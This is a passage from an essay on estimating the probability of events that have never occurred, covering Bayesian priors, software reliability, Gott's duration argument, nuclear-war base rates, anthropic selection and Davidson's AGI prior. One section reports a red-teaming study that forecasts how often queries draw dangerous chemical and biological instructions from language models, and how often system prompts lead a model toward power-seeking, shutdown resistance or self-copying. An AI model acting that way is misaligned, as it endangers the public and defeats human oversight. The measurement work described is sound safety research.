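The table gives no limits for the Haldane prior because, when no events have been recorded, the area under its curve near zero is infinite, so Bayes' theorem does not give a usable probability distribution.

A single event would bring the estimates from the three priors much closer, relative to their size. After one event in 1,000 trials, the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors put the chance of an event on the next trial at 0.20%, 0.15% and 0.10%. After ten events, they give 1.10%, 1.05% and 1.00%. More trials without an event do not narrow the gap in this way. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, makes the same point about the whole posterior distribution. After one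 event in 40 trials, the probability that the true chance exceeds 1/40 is 73%, 57% and 37% under the same three priors. Kerman proposes adding one third of a virtual event and one third of a virtual non-event, which gives 51% and so favours neither direction. This test of neutrality does not work when there are no events, because the true chance cannot be lower than an observed frequency of zero.

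Kerman reports that Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008), criticised priors with a virtual count below 1, especially those close to zero, for influencing the result too much. In an extreme case, with 0.001 virtual trials on each side, the prior puts almost half its weight on chances below one in a million and almost half on chances above 999,999 in a million. One trial without the event removes nearly all the weight on the high chances. The analyst is then 98.6% sure that the event's chance is below one in a million, whereas the uniform prior would give that claim a probability of two in a million after the same trial.

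The Jeffreys prior has a milder form of the same fault, as its curve also rises without limit towards zero. Tuyl and colleagues (2009) favour the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common ignorance priors that agree with the rule of three. That seems weak support, because the rule is a convention for setting limits and the uniform prior still overstates the risk of the new contrast agent. In *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024) also consider assigning some prior probability to a chance of exactly zero, as Haldane's rule does.

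Equally defensible priors for expressing ignorance can give estimates that differ by a factor of two, so it makes more sense to look for relevant knowledge than to argue over which of these priors to use. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) describes how reliability engineers do this. Upper limits and the Jeffreys prior give pessimistic estimates, but engineers can also build a prior from the records of similar equipment, which often gives more accurate results.

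### Software that has never failed

Engineers call the event a "failure", so a failure-free test has zero events. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for software that has passed every test. The formulas combine the results of random testing with prior assumptions about the program and information about the inputs it will receive.

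The choice of test inputs matters because a program can work reliably on common inputs but fail often on rare ones. If 1% of inputs in real use are unusual, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about ten of them. Even if the program handles all ten correctly, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate for unusual inputs is 26%.

A system that shuts down a dangerous plant has to work on each demand, meaning each occasion when it is needed. To show with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, testers need 4,603 demands without a failure, which is feasible. If a failure occurs, the engineers will want to remove the fault, and the repaired program is strictly a new one. The earlier demands are still some evidence about it, but how much depends on whether the repair worked and introduced no other fault, which can't be determined from the old record.

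Testing cannot practically demonstrate much lower failure rates. Designers of the computers that fly some airliners have aimed for a failure probability of one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. Operating time doesn't divide naturally into trials, but the result here is the same whether one counts hours or minutes.

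The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that this limit is intrinsic, and that better statistics would not help much because there is too little evidence for so strong a claim. Under Laplace's rule, after 989 failure-free hours of testing, a ten-hour flight has a 99% chance of passing without a failure. For the same confidence about the ten million hours that a fleet might fly, the test would have to run for 990 million hours without a failure.

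A strong enough prior removes the difficulty on paper. If the prior counts as one millionth of a virtual failure in one virtual hour, 1,000 hours of testing without failure bring the estimated failure rate down to one in a billion per hour. But the prior already put the rate at one in a million, so the testing lowered it only a thousandfold. Anyone who relies on the result needs grounds for that prior, such as a proof that the code meets its specification.

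### A possibility measure in place of a prior

Martin and colleagues propose using no prior. They give each possible value of the chance a "possibility", which measures how compatible that value is with the record.

After ten trials without the event, a chance of one half has a possibility of about 0.2%, calculated in two steps. The first step compares the probability of the record under a chance of one half, which is 1/1,024, with its probability under the best-fitting chance, which is zero and makes the record certain. The second step assumes that the true chance is one half and adds up the probabilities of all the results that one half fits this badly or worse. Only two results qualify, no events and ten events, so the possibility is 2/1,024. A chance of 10% has a possibility of 42%, and every chance below about 3.7% has a possibility of 100%. Statisticians would call these numbers p-values.

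The possibility of a range is that of its most possible member, not a sum as with probabilities, so the claim "the chance is between 10% and 30%" also has a possibility of 42%. That is only an upper bound on the claim's probability. The lower bound is 100% minus the possibility that the claim is false. Here the lower bound is zero, because chances outside the range fit the record perfectly.

The chances whose possibility is above 5% form a 95% confidence set, which misses the true chance in at most 5% of repetitions, whatever that chance is. For ten successes in ten trials, Martin and colleagues find that this set runs from 73.3% to 100%. By symmetry, the set for an event that never happened in ten trials runs from 0% to 26.7%. Its upper end is slightly above the exact 25.9% behind the rule of three because the new method also counts surprising results at the other extreme.

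To get a single estimate, they choose the number that minimizes a pessimistic measure of squared error. At each level of possibility, they take the worst error among the chances above that level, and then average over the levels. In their comparison for runs of up to 30 trials, the estimate generally lies between Laplace's and Jeffreys's. After two trials it equals Laplace's, which is 1/4 for an event that has not occurred. After ten trials without the event, it is between Jeffreys's 4.5% and Laplace's 8.3%.

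The method hardly changes the numbers, but it adds a guarantee about error rates that does not depend on anyone's prior, which is useful when there really is no prior information. The single estimate still depends on the choice of error measure. Martin and colleagues concede that assuming no prior knowledge is quite unrealistic. In the contrast agent case, it would mean ignoring the old agent's record, which is the most useful thing the radiologist knows. The researchers are working on versions that can use partial knowledge.

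### Forecasting from near misses

Like Johnson's postulate, all these methods leave out near misses. The statistician Gelman (2005) considers this a waste of data. None of 50 listed US presidential elections ended in a tie, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/52 that the next one will. Gelman would rather model precursors, such as how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie. If one state result in 100 came that close, and the margins were spread evenly within that range, the chance of an exact tie in a given state would be about one in two million.

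*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to measure near misses in language models. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users send billions afterwards. A query that gets a harmless reply once may get a harmful one on the hundredth attempt. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, therefore estimated each test query's probability of producing the harmful behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability.

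The forecast is for the highest such probability among many more queries. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 100. The logarithm has halved, so the worst in 10,000 should have 1 in 10, and the worst in 100,000 about 32%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

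They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with a factor of 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the test queries. The other 28% of forecasts must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In safety work, a forecast that is too low is usually worse than one that is too high.

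The closest match to a zero-event problem is a forecast of how often queries cross a threshold that at most a tiny fraction of test queries could reach. The researchers made forecasts only when the true share of such queries was below 1/n, where n is the number of test queries. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method by a factor of 2,000 or more. The rule of three would have given 3/n for every substance, however close its worst query came to the threshold.

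Jones and colleagues also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and used multiple-choice questions to see whether any would lead it to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. When no instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of how often instructions would do so were off by a factor of about 11. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

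Even a low maximum probability per query does not ensure safety across many queries. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The researchers also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 queries, with an average error of a factor of 20.

The experiments covered an increase of at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion is an increase of six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue but could not check it at that scale. They also drew the test queries and the later ones at random from the same source, which makes them exchangeable, unlike successive years. Real users' queries do not all come from one source, and people who want harmful instructions will change their queries when the first ones fail.

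## Continuous time and the choice of a trial, 1993 to 2022

Nothing about a geological fault makes a year, a month or a day the natural trial. In Sevilla and Erdil's earthquake example, the chance that a second quiet decade follows the first was 2/3 with one trial per decade and 11/21, or 52.4%, with yearly trials. If someone cuts the decade into N equal pieces, the answer is

(N + 1) / (2N + 1).

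Monthly trials give 50.2%, and as the pieces shrink the answer approaches 1/2.

Each choice of trial length implies a different prior. The prior probability of a quiet first decade was 1/(N+1), where N is the number of trials in a decade. That is 1/11 with yearly trials, 1/121 with monthly trials and about 1 in 316 million with trials of one second. These priors differ enormously, but ten quiet years are such strong evidence against high earthquake rates that the probability of another quiet decade is always between 1/2 and 2/3.

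### A prior that ignores the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil fix the problem by replacing trials with a rate, λ, the average number of events per unit of time. (This λ is unrelated to Carnap's.) They model the events as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant rate. The probability of no event in a period of length t is then e^(−λt).

The unknown rate needs a prior, and they require it to stay the same when the unit of time changes. Let f(λ) be the height of the prior's curve at rate λ. Changing the unit multiplies every rate by a constant c, and the prior stays the same only if c × f(cλ) = f(λ). Setting λ = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the height must be proportional to 1/λ. This prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so a rate between 1 and 10 events a century is as probable as one between 10 and 100.

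Suppose that S events occurred in a period of length T. The probability of this record is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT), and multiplying by the prior gives a curve proportional to λ^(S−1) × e^(−λT). To find the probability of no event in a further period t, average e^(−λt) under that curve:

∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ.

The lower integral is (S−1)!/T^S, and the upper one is the same with T + t in place of T. The result is

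(T/(T+t))^S, or (1 + t/T)^(−S).

After two earthquakes in ten years, the next ten years are quiet with probability 1/4, whether one measures them in years or in seconds.

### When nothing has happened

When S = 0, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the event will not occur, however long the period ahead. As with the Haldane prior, the area under the curve near zero is infinite until the record contains an event.

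Sevilla and Erdil recover a usable answer by two routes. One is to take the limit of Laplace's rule as the trials get shorter, an idea they credit to Eric Neyman. The other is a very restricted version of Solomonoff's prior. It considers only programs that print k zeros and then ones for ever, with weights proportional to 1/k². The programs with k above some large number M have a total weight of about 1/M, so after N zeros the probability that the zeros continue to M is N/M. Both routes give the probability of no event in a further period t as

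T / (T + t).

This is the formula for S = 1, so it amounts to adding one virtual event to the record. Both routes also assume that the event will happen eventually, the limit because Laplace's rule does and the other because it excludes the program that prints zeros for ever. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the virtual event makes low rates unlikely and the formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They still recommend adding the virtual event in every case, because otherwise a record with one event would give the same forecast as a record with none.

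Requiring forecasts not to depend on the unit of time does not determine how large the virtual event should be. A flat prior over λ gives T/(T+t), which amounts to adding one whole event to the 1/λ prior. Other powers of λ add other amounts, and none of the resulting forecasts depends on the unit, because changing the unit only multiplies the prior by a constant that cancels. Continuous time removes the choice of trial, but the choice of prior remains as important as it was for Laplace. With half a virtual event, the probability that a quiet decade follows a quiet decade is 71%, and with a tenth of one it is 93%.

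The formula performs worst when the record is short. One day after the Gherkin opened, it would have given a probability of 365/366 that the building would collapse within a year.

A forecaster must still choose a unit of exposure, such as years or flights. Suppose an airline made a million flights in the past decade without a crash and plans three million in the next. The chance of another decade without a crash is 1/2 if the forecaster counts years, but 1/4 if they count flights. Davidson faced a similar choice between years, researchers and computing power when forecasting AGI.

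### A record that starts with the event

People often know when an event last happened but not how long anyone had been watching for it before then. If they start the record at the first known event, the record is certain to include that event. Its presence gives no information about the rate, so Sevilla and Erdil leave it out of the count.

Their example is earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Writing in 2022, they put the latest one seven years earlier and calculated the probability of another in the 7.5 years left before 2030. The latest earthquake isn't counted because it starts the record, and the virtual event takes its place. The probability is therefore 7.5/(7 + 7.5), or 52%.

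If the record instead starts at the third most recent earthquake, in 2010, it covers 12 years and two later earthquakes, and they calculate a probability of about 62%. This calculation omits the virtual event they recommend elsewhere. Adding it to the two real events raises the probability by 15 percentage points to 77%, close to the 76% from Laplace's rule with monthly trials.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

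The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had reached T/(T+t) much earlier, without a prior over rates. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, repeats Gott's account of a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future is three times as long as its past, and at the end it is a third as long. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

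More generally, an observer at a random moment has probability T/(T+t) of being in the first T/(T+t) of something's total duration. Gott concludes that something T years old will last at least another t years with that probability. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott applied the argument to humanity. If the species is 200,000 years old, the argument gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

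Caves objects that Gott's argument works only for someone who does not know the thing's age. About half of the people at a ball game are in the first half of their lives, but that does not give a woman celebrating her fiftieth birthday an even chance of reaching 100, or one chance in three of reaching 150, as Gott's formula implies. Once her age is known, the right method is to take what one already believed about human lifespans and rule out those under 50.

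In 1994 Gott accepted a Bayesian version of the argument, which starts with a prior over total durations and then treats the visit as equally likely to come at any moment within the duration. Caves found a mistake in this version too. The chance that a visitor at a random moment comes across something is proportional to how long it lasts. Correcting for this exactly cancels the effect of treating all moments within the duration as equally likely, so the random timing does not affect the forecast.

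Caves showed that Gott's formula holds for a known age only if the prior over total durations D is proportional to 1/D², which is reasonable when someone cannot identify any time scale. This is also the prior behind Sevilla and Erdil's formula for S = 0. A flat prior over rates implies waiting times with a density proportional to 1/D², and their restricted version of Solomonoff's prior gives its programs weights of 1/k². Because these methods share an assumption, their agreement is weak support for the answer.

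Caves also offered Gott a bet, described in *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008). A list of 24 dogs belonging to members of a physics department included six aged over ten. Gott's formula gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 per dog, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long, and Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, and none had reached twice its age at the time of the offer.

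Gott replied that the formula applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. In *Space Longevity*, he reports a test of that kind on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. The 95% ranges were right for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. This is good evidence that the formula works on average for a group chosen without regard to time in office, but the dog example shows how badly it can do for members whose age is informative.

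Age can matter even for something that does not wear out. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that if the hazard, the chance of ending in the next unit of time, is constant but its size is uncertain, a longer past predicts a longer future, because survival is evidence that the hazard is low. The age of an atom with a known half-life is irrelevant because its hazard is already known.

### Nuclear war since 1949

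The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so by the end of 2024 two or more countries had possessed such weapons for 75 years without a nuclear war between them. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives a probability of 1/77 for such a war in the next year, and the time-invariant rule gives 1/76. After such a long record, the length of a trial hardly affects the estimate, but the start date and the definition of the event still affect it.

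| Event and start of the record | Years to end of 2024 | Within a year | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war between nuclear powers, from 1949 | 75 | 1.3% | 21% |
| Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO, from 1953 | 71 | 1.4% | 22% |
| The same exchange, from 1991 | 33 | 2.9% | 38% |
| Any use in war, from the 1945 bombings, leaving them out | 79 | 1.3% | 20% |
| Any use in war, from 1945, counting the bombings as one event | 79 | 2.5% | 36% |

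Starting in 1991, as one row does, doubles the estimate because it discards the earlier quiet years, even though an analyst might choose that date because the end of the Cold War reduced the danger. The last two rows describe the same history, but only one counts the bombings. It is right to leave them out if they are the reason for starting in 1945, and to count them if the analyst chose the period for another reason, such as the first nuclear test that July.

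A more basic problem is that the formula ignores the severity of the event. "A nuclear war" and "a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people" have both failed to happen since 1949, so both get 21%. These estimates can both be right only if every nuclear war would kill that many people. The remedy is to multiply the chance of any nuclear exchange by the chance that it escalates that far. The second probability can't be estimated from a record that contains no exchanges.

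Expert forecasts vary with severity. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier surveys. In 2005, security experts gave a nuclear attack a median probability equivalent to 2.2% a year. In 2022, specialists in catastrophic risk gave 0.11% a year for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity. The groups and dates differ, so severity may not explain the whole gap.

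Williams and colleagues' own survey asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 forecasters with strong records of accuracy. For T/(T+t) to imply a 5% chance, the record without such an event would have to be 380 years long instead of 75, and for 1% it would have to be 1,980 years long. The respondents were using other information, such as their views on deterrence and current conflicts, although nobody can yet check whether it made them more accurate.

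Forecasters who use Laplace's rule often adjust it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the risk of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. One member counted years from 1953 and halved the result, commenting that Laplace's rule tends to overestimate. For the coming year, halving the result has almost the same effect as using half a virtual event. The group's combined estimate was equivalent to about 0.8% a year. The group considered an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year too high for ordinary times since the Cold War, so much of the 0.8% was due to the invasion.

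Even if the forecasters had agreed on a base rate, they would still have disagreed on the final forecast. In the same exercise, eight forecasters estimated the probability of dying within a month in a nuclear explosion in London. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), their answers ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

### Disasters that leave no observers

Anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it has not, whatever the risk was, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to check. A long record of survival therefore seems worthless as evidence about that risk, much as a survey of living people cannot show how many have died.

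In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates from historical frequencies are systematically too low for catastrophes that would destroy their observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, takes from them an example in which each period has a one in two chance of a vast volcanic eruption, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. The probability that a period has no eruption is 0.5, and the probability that it has one that humanity survives is 0.05. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, of their past periods, although the true chance is 5.5 times as high.

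In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how much this effect could matter for natural risks. They first calculated limits on the risk without accounting for it. If the chance of extinction is μ a year, a species survives t years with probability e^(−μt). They took *Homo sapiens* to have survived for 200,000 years, which has a probability of one in ten if μ is 1 in 87,000 and one in a million if μ is 1 in 14,000. They concluded that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the first limit to 1 in 870,000.

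This is the rule of three with different cut-offs, so the one in ten is not the probability that the risk exceeds the limit.

To test for selection, they assumed that a species must take some step, such as developing language or science, before it can examine its own past. They calculated how probable the 200,000-year record would be among species that take this step. If the chance of taking the step is the same every year, the modest limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000, however small that chance is.

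The limit moves so little because species facing a high risk of extinction must develop science quickly or not at all. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, while science typically takes a million years to develop. The few species that achieve science before dying out will do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they will have a short past, unlike humans.

This reasoning fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is exactly 200,000 years, every species that examines its record will find that it has survived at least that long, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method cannot rule anything out from the record. They consider such rigid timing implausible. With a typical extinction time of 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 200,000 is e^(−20), about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who thinks humanity might have been that lucky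 should also allow some chance of science developing early. The pace of human development did vary. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

They also compared their limits with records less exposed to the selection effect:

- The highest of their estimates for mammals is a typical extinction rate of about 1 in 560,000 a year.
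- The median span of human-like species in the fossil record is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps.
- Eighteen mass extinctions in 541 million years make about one every 30 million years.

Large volcanic eruptions occur once every 17,000 years by one estimate, but most of them probably do not threaten extinction. People in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

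Thomas argues that no correction was needed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it as given that humans became able to study their past, and ask what the 200,000 years add. But humans had to survive to become able to do so, and that survival is evidence of a low risk. The full evidence is that humanity has survived to the present and developed science. The probability of this evidence is e^(−μt) multiplied by the probability that a surviving species develops science in that time. The second factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when one compares different values of μ, even if science takes exactly 200,000 years to develop.

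The volcanic example works the same way. Suppose that eleven periods contain one eruption, which humanity survived. This history is 72 times as probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/11 as it is if the chance is 1/2. The one-in-ten chance of surviving the eruption multiplies both probabilities, so it cancels, and the comparison is the same as for eleven coin tosses with one head. Ćirković and colleagues are right about what survivors would see if the chance were 1/2, but humanity would then have been very unlikely to survive.

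Thomas imagines a Martian who studies the Earth and would exist whatever happened here. Unlike a human, the Martian could have found humanity extinct, but both now have the same information about Earth's history and should draw the same conclusion. The argument assumes that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live, and Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute this. The assumption seems reasonable, and for natural extinction the dispute matters little unless the timing of science was almost fixed.

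For newer dangers, the shortness of the record matters more than any selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If he was right, and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' highest limit for natural causes. Seventy-five years of survival cannot exclude such a risk, because the calculation that gave a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction gives one of about 3% a year for extinction by nuclear war.

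## Davidson's 2021 prior for the arrival of AGI

Like nuclear war between nuclear powers, AGI has a short record with no occurrences. Davidson, writing for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, where AI research is usually said to have begun. Once a year this person learns how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. At the end of 2020 nobody has, and Davidson asked how likely the person should think AGI is to arrive by the end of 2036.

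The date comes from a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years above 10%. Davidson wanted an estimate to compare with it.

The isolated person may use general knowledge, such as how long ambitious research has taken in other fields and the fact that most experts think AGI is possible. They may not use evidence about what AI systems can do, experts' guesses about dates, or estimates of how much computing power AGI would need. Even "AGI won't arrive by 2023, because today's systems are some way off" is excluded. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for readers to adjust using the excluded evidence.

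### Twenty per cent, and why Davidson rejected it

Counting from the end of 1956, there were 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule gives AGI a probability of 1/66 in the next year. The probability of 16 more years without it is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

so AGI arrives by 2036 with probability 16/81, or about 20%. (The full report prints one factor too many in this product, which makes little difference.)

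Davidson rejects the 20% because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. The 91% figure also depends on the length of a trial, which has no natural value here.

| Length of a trial | AGI within the first ten years | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
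| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The last column hardly changes, since 64 years is long compared with any of these trials. Choosing a better trial length would therefore not fix the forecast for 2036. The Jeffreys prior, which gives 82% for the first ten years, would not fix it either.

Sixty-four years of failure have corrected much of the early optimism, but not all of it. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet. But people in 1956 already had another reason for doubt, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, or even their tenth. Including that knowledge in the prior lowers the forecast for 2036 as well as the forecasts for the early years.

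### The generalised rule

Davidson's remedy is to treat Laplace's calculation as one setting of a rule with four inputs:

- the regime start-time, from which one counts failures (1956 in the calculation above);
- the trial definition (a calendar year);
- the first-trial probability (1/2);
- the number of virtual successes (1).

When common sense and comparable cases determine the inputs, Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior.

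The formula is the beta rule in different notation. Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. There must then be vN virtual trials in all, since v successes have to make up a fraction 1/N of them. After n real failures, the share of successes among all trials is v/(vN + n), and dividing top and bottom by v gives the hazard,

1 / (N + n/v).

Davidson's central case has N = 300 and v = 1, so the prior holds one virtual success and 299 virtual failures. After 64 real failures the hazard is 1/364. The probability of 16 more years without AGI is

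363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2%, for AGI by 2036.

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. A person who starts at 1/300 in 1956 therefore gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years. At the end of 2020, with AGI still not here, the same person gives it an even chance of arriving within the next 363 years. They still give it an 18% chance of arriving by 2100, because the distribution is very spread out.

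As Davidson notes, the case v = 1 is mathematically the same as Carnap's preferred measure. In Carnap's 1945 formula, N would be the number of finest descriptions in the language, one of which is "AGI arrives". Carnap derived N from the language's vocabulary, while Davidson tries to estimate it from history.

Davidson fixes the number of virtual successes, v, whereas Carnap's later practice was to fix the total number of virtual trials, λ. Suppose λ is 20. If the first-trial probability is 1/2, 20 failures lower the probability of success on the next trial to 1/4, which is a small change after such a surprising run. If the first-trial probability is 1/500, the same 20 failures halve it to 1/1,000, although 20 failures should hardly surprise anyone who expected one success in 500 trials. If v is fixed at 10 instead, 20 failures lower the probability to 1/4 in the first case but only to 1/502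 in the second.

### Why months and years now agree

Under Laplace's rule, the first trial has a 50% chance of success whether it lasts a month or a decade, which is why the early forecasts in the table differ. Davidson instead fixes the chance of success over a given period and calculates the first-trial probability from that.

Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With v = 1, the probability of no success in the first n trials is

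(N − 1) / (N − 1 + n).

If trials are years, n is 20, and N − 1 must be 180 for this to equal 90%. If trials are months, n is 240 and N − 1 must be 2,160. Every quantity in the fraction is twelve times larger, so the fraction doesn't change, and neither does any other forecast over whole years. For example, the probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is 16/260 with yearly trials and 192/3,120 with monthly trials, both 6.2%. With other values of v, the forecasts match only approximately, but very closely once the trials are short.

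In continuous time, this is equivalent to adding 180 years of imaginary failure to the quiet period T in Sevilla and Erdil's formula, T/(T + t). The forecaster now has to judge how hard the problem looked in 1956 instead of choosing a trial length, and that judgement is at least about the problem itself.

### What the 64 years cannot settle

The 64 years of failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020 are strong evidence against Laplace's prior. That prior gave such a run of failures a probability of only 1/65, whereas a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave it 82%. Someone who found the two priors equally credible in 1956 should have been 98% sure of the second by the end of 2020.

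However, the record does little to distinguish between lower first-trial probabilities. A value of 1/100 made 64 failures 61% likely, and a value of 1/1,000 made them 94% likely. The record is thus only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower value, while the two forecasts for 2036 differ by a factor of six, so the choice between them has to rest mostly on other evidence or assumptions.

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability using reference classes, which are groups of past cases that AGI resembles in some respect. He derives an estimate from each class, then weighs the classes by relevance.

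| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
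| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

### Fields that reached their goals

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, lists scientific and technical successes for the reference class with the most weight. In 1895 physicists did not know about electrons or the atomic nucleus, and by 1970 they had the standard model of particle physics. In 1927 biologists did not know that DNA carried genetic information, and by 1957 they understood its relation to proteins. The first commercial steam engine dates from 1712, and by 1860 steam supplied 80% of power in the United States. The successes on the list took 78 years on average. Taken at face value, that suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 50 years.

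The list contains only successes, so Davidson divides by three. That factor is a guess, since nobody has counted the failures. He lowers the estimate further because AGI is unusually ambitious and might need thousands of specialised systems. These adjustments lead to the conservative estimate of 1/300, or a 25% chance within a century.

I would be surprised if selection were the only trouble.

Few of the milestones on the list were goals at the outset. Nobody in 1895 was aiming at the standard model, for example. AI researchers announced their goal in advance, and the supplement acknowledges that such efforts may succeed less often than open-ended exploration.

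The lower limit of 1/3,000 gives AGI about a 3% chance of arriving within a century of effort. Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to go below that for a well-funded field whose central aim most experts consider achievable, especially as the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible.

### Revolutions, rival projects and conjectures

AGI would also transform work and society, which technology has rarely done. Davidson counts two such transformations, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Two in 10,000 years would suggest an annual chance of 1 in 5,000. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the resulting chance for 1957 at between 1/40 and 1/130. AGI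 is only one of the transformations that might occur, so its chance should be no higher.

The assumption about progress raises the estimate at least 38-fold, and two events are too few to test it. The reference class is still useful for answering the common argument that AGI is unrealistic because it would change too much, since it offers a way to estimate how rare such changes are. On Davidson's assumption, they are not rare enough to make the probability of AGI negligible.

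Davidson uses the third class to check the method. If AGI is given a fair chance because a research field is pursuing it, other fields' ambitious goals should be given one too, and together those chances could imply an absurd number of breakthroughs. Davidson supposes that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 successes among them in ten years. Each technology then has at most a 1/200 chance of arriving per year. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to that level after a century of failure. Both the number of technologies and the expected number of successes are guesses, and Davidson puts very little weight on the precise figures.

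Mathematical conjectures have the best data, but they are the loosest analogy to AGI. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports on conjectures that the research group AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. The share still open fell by half about every 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being resolved each year. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and that especially hard conjectures may be more likely to become notable.

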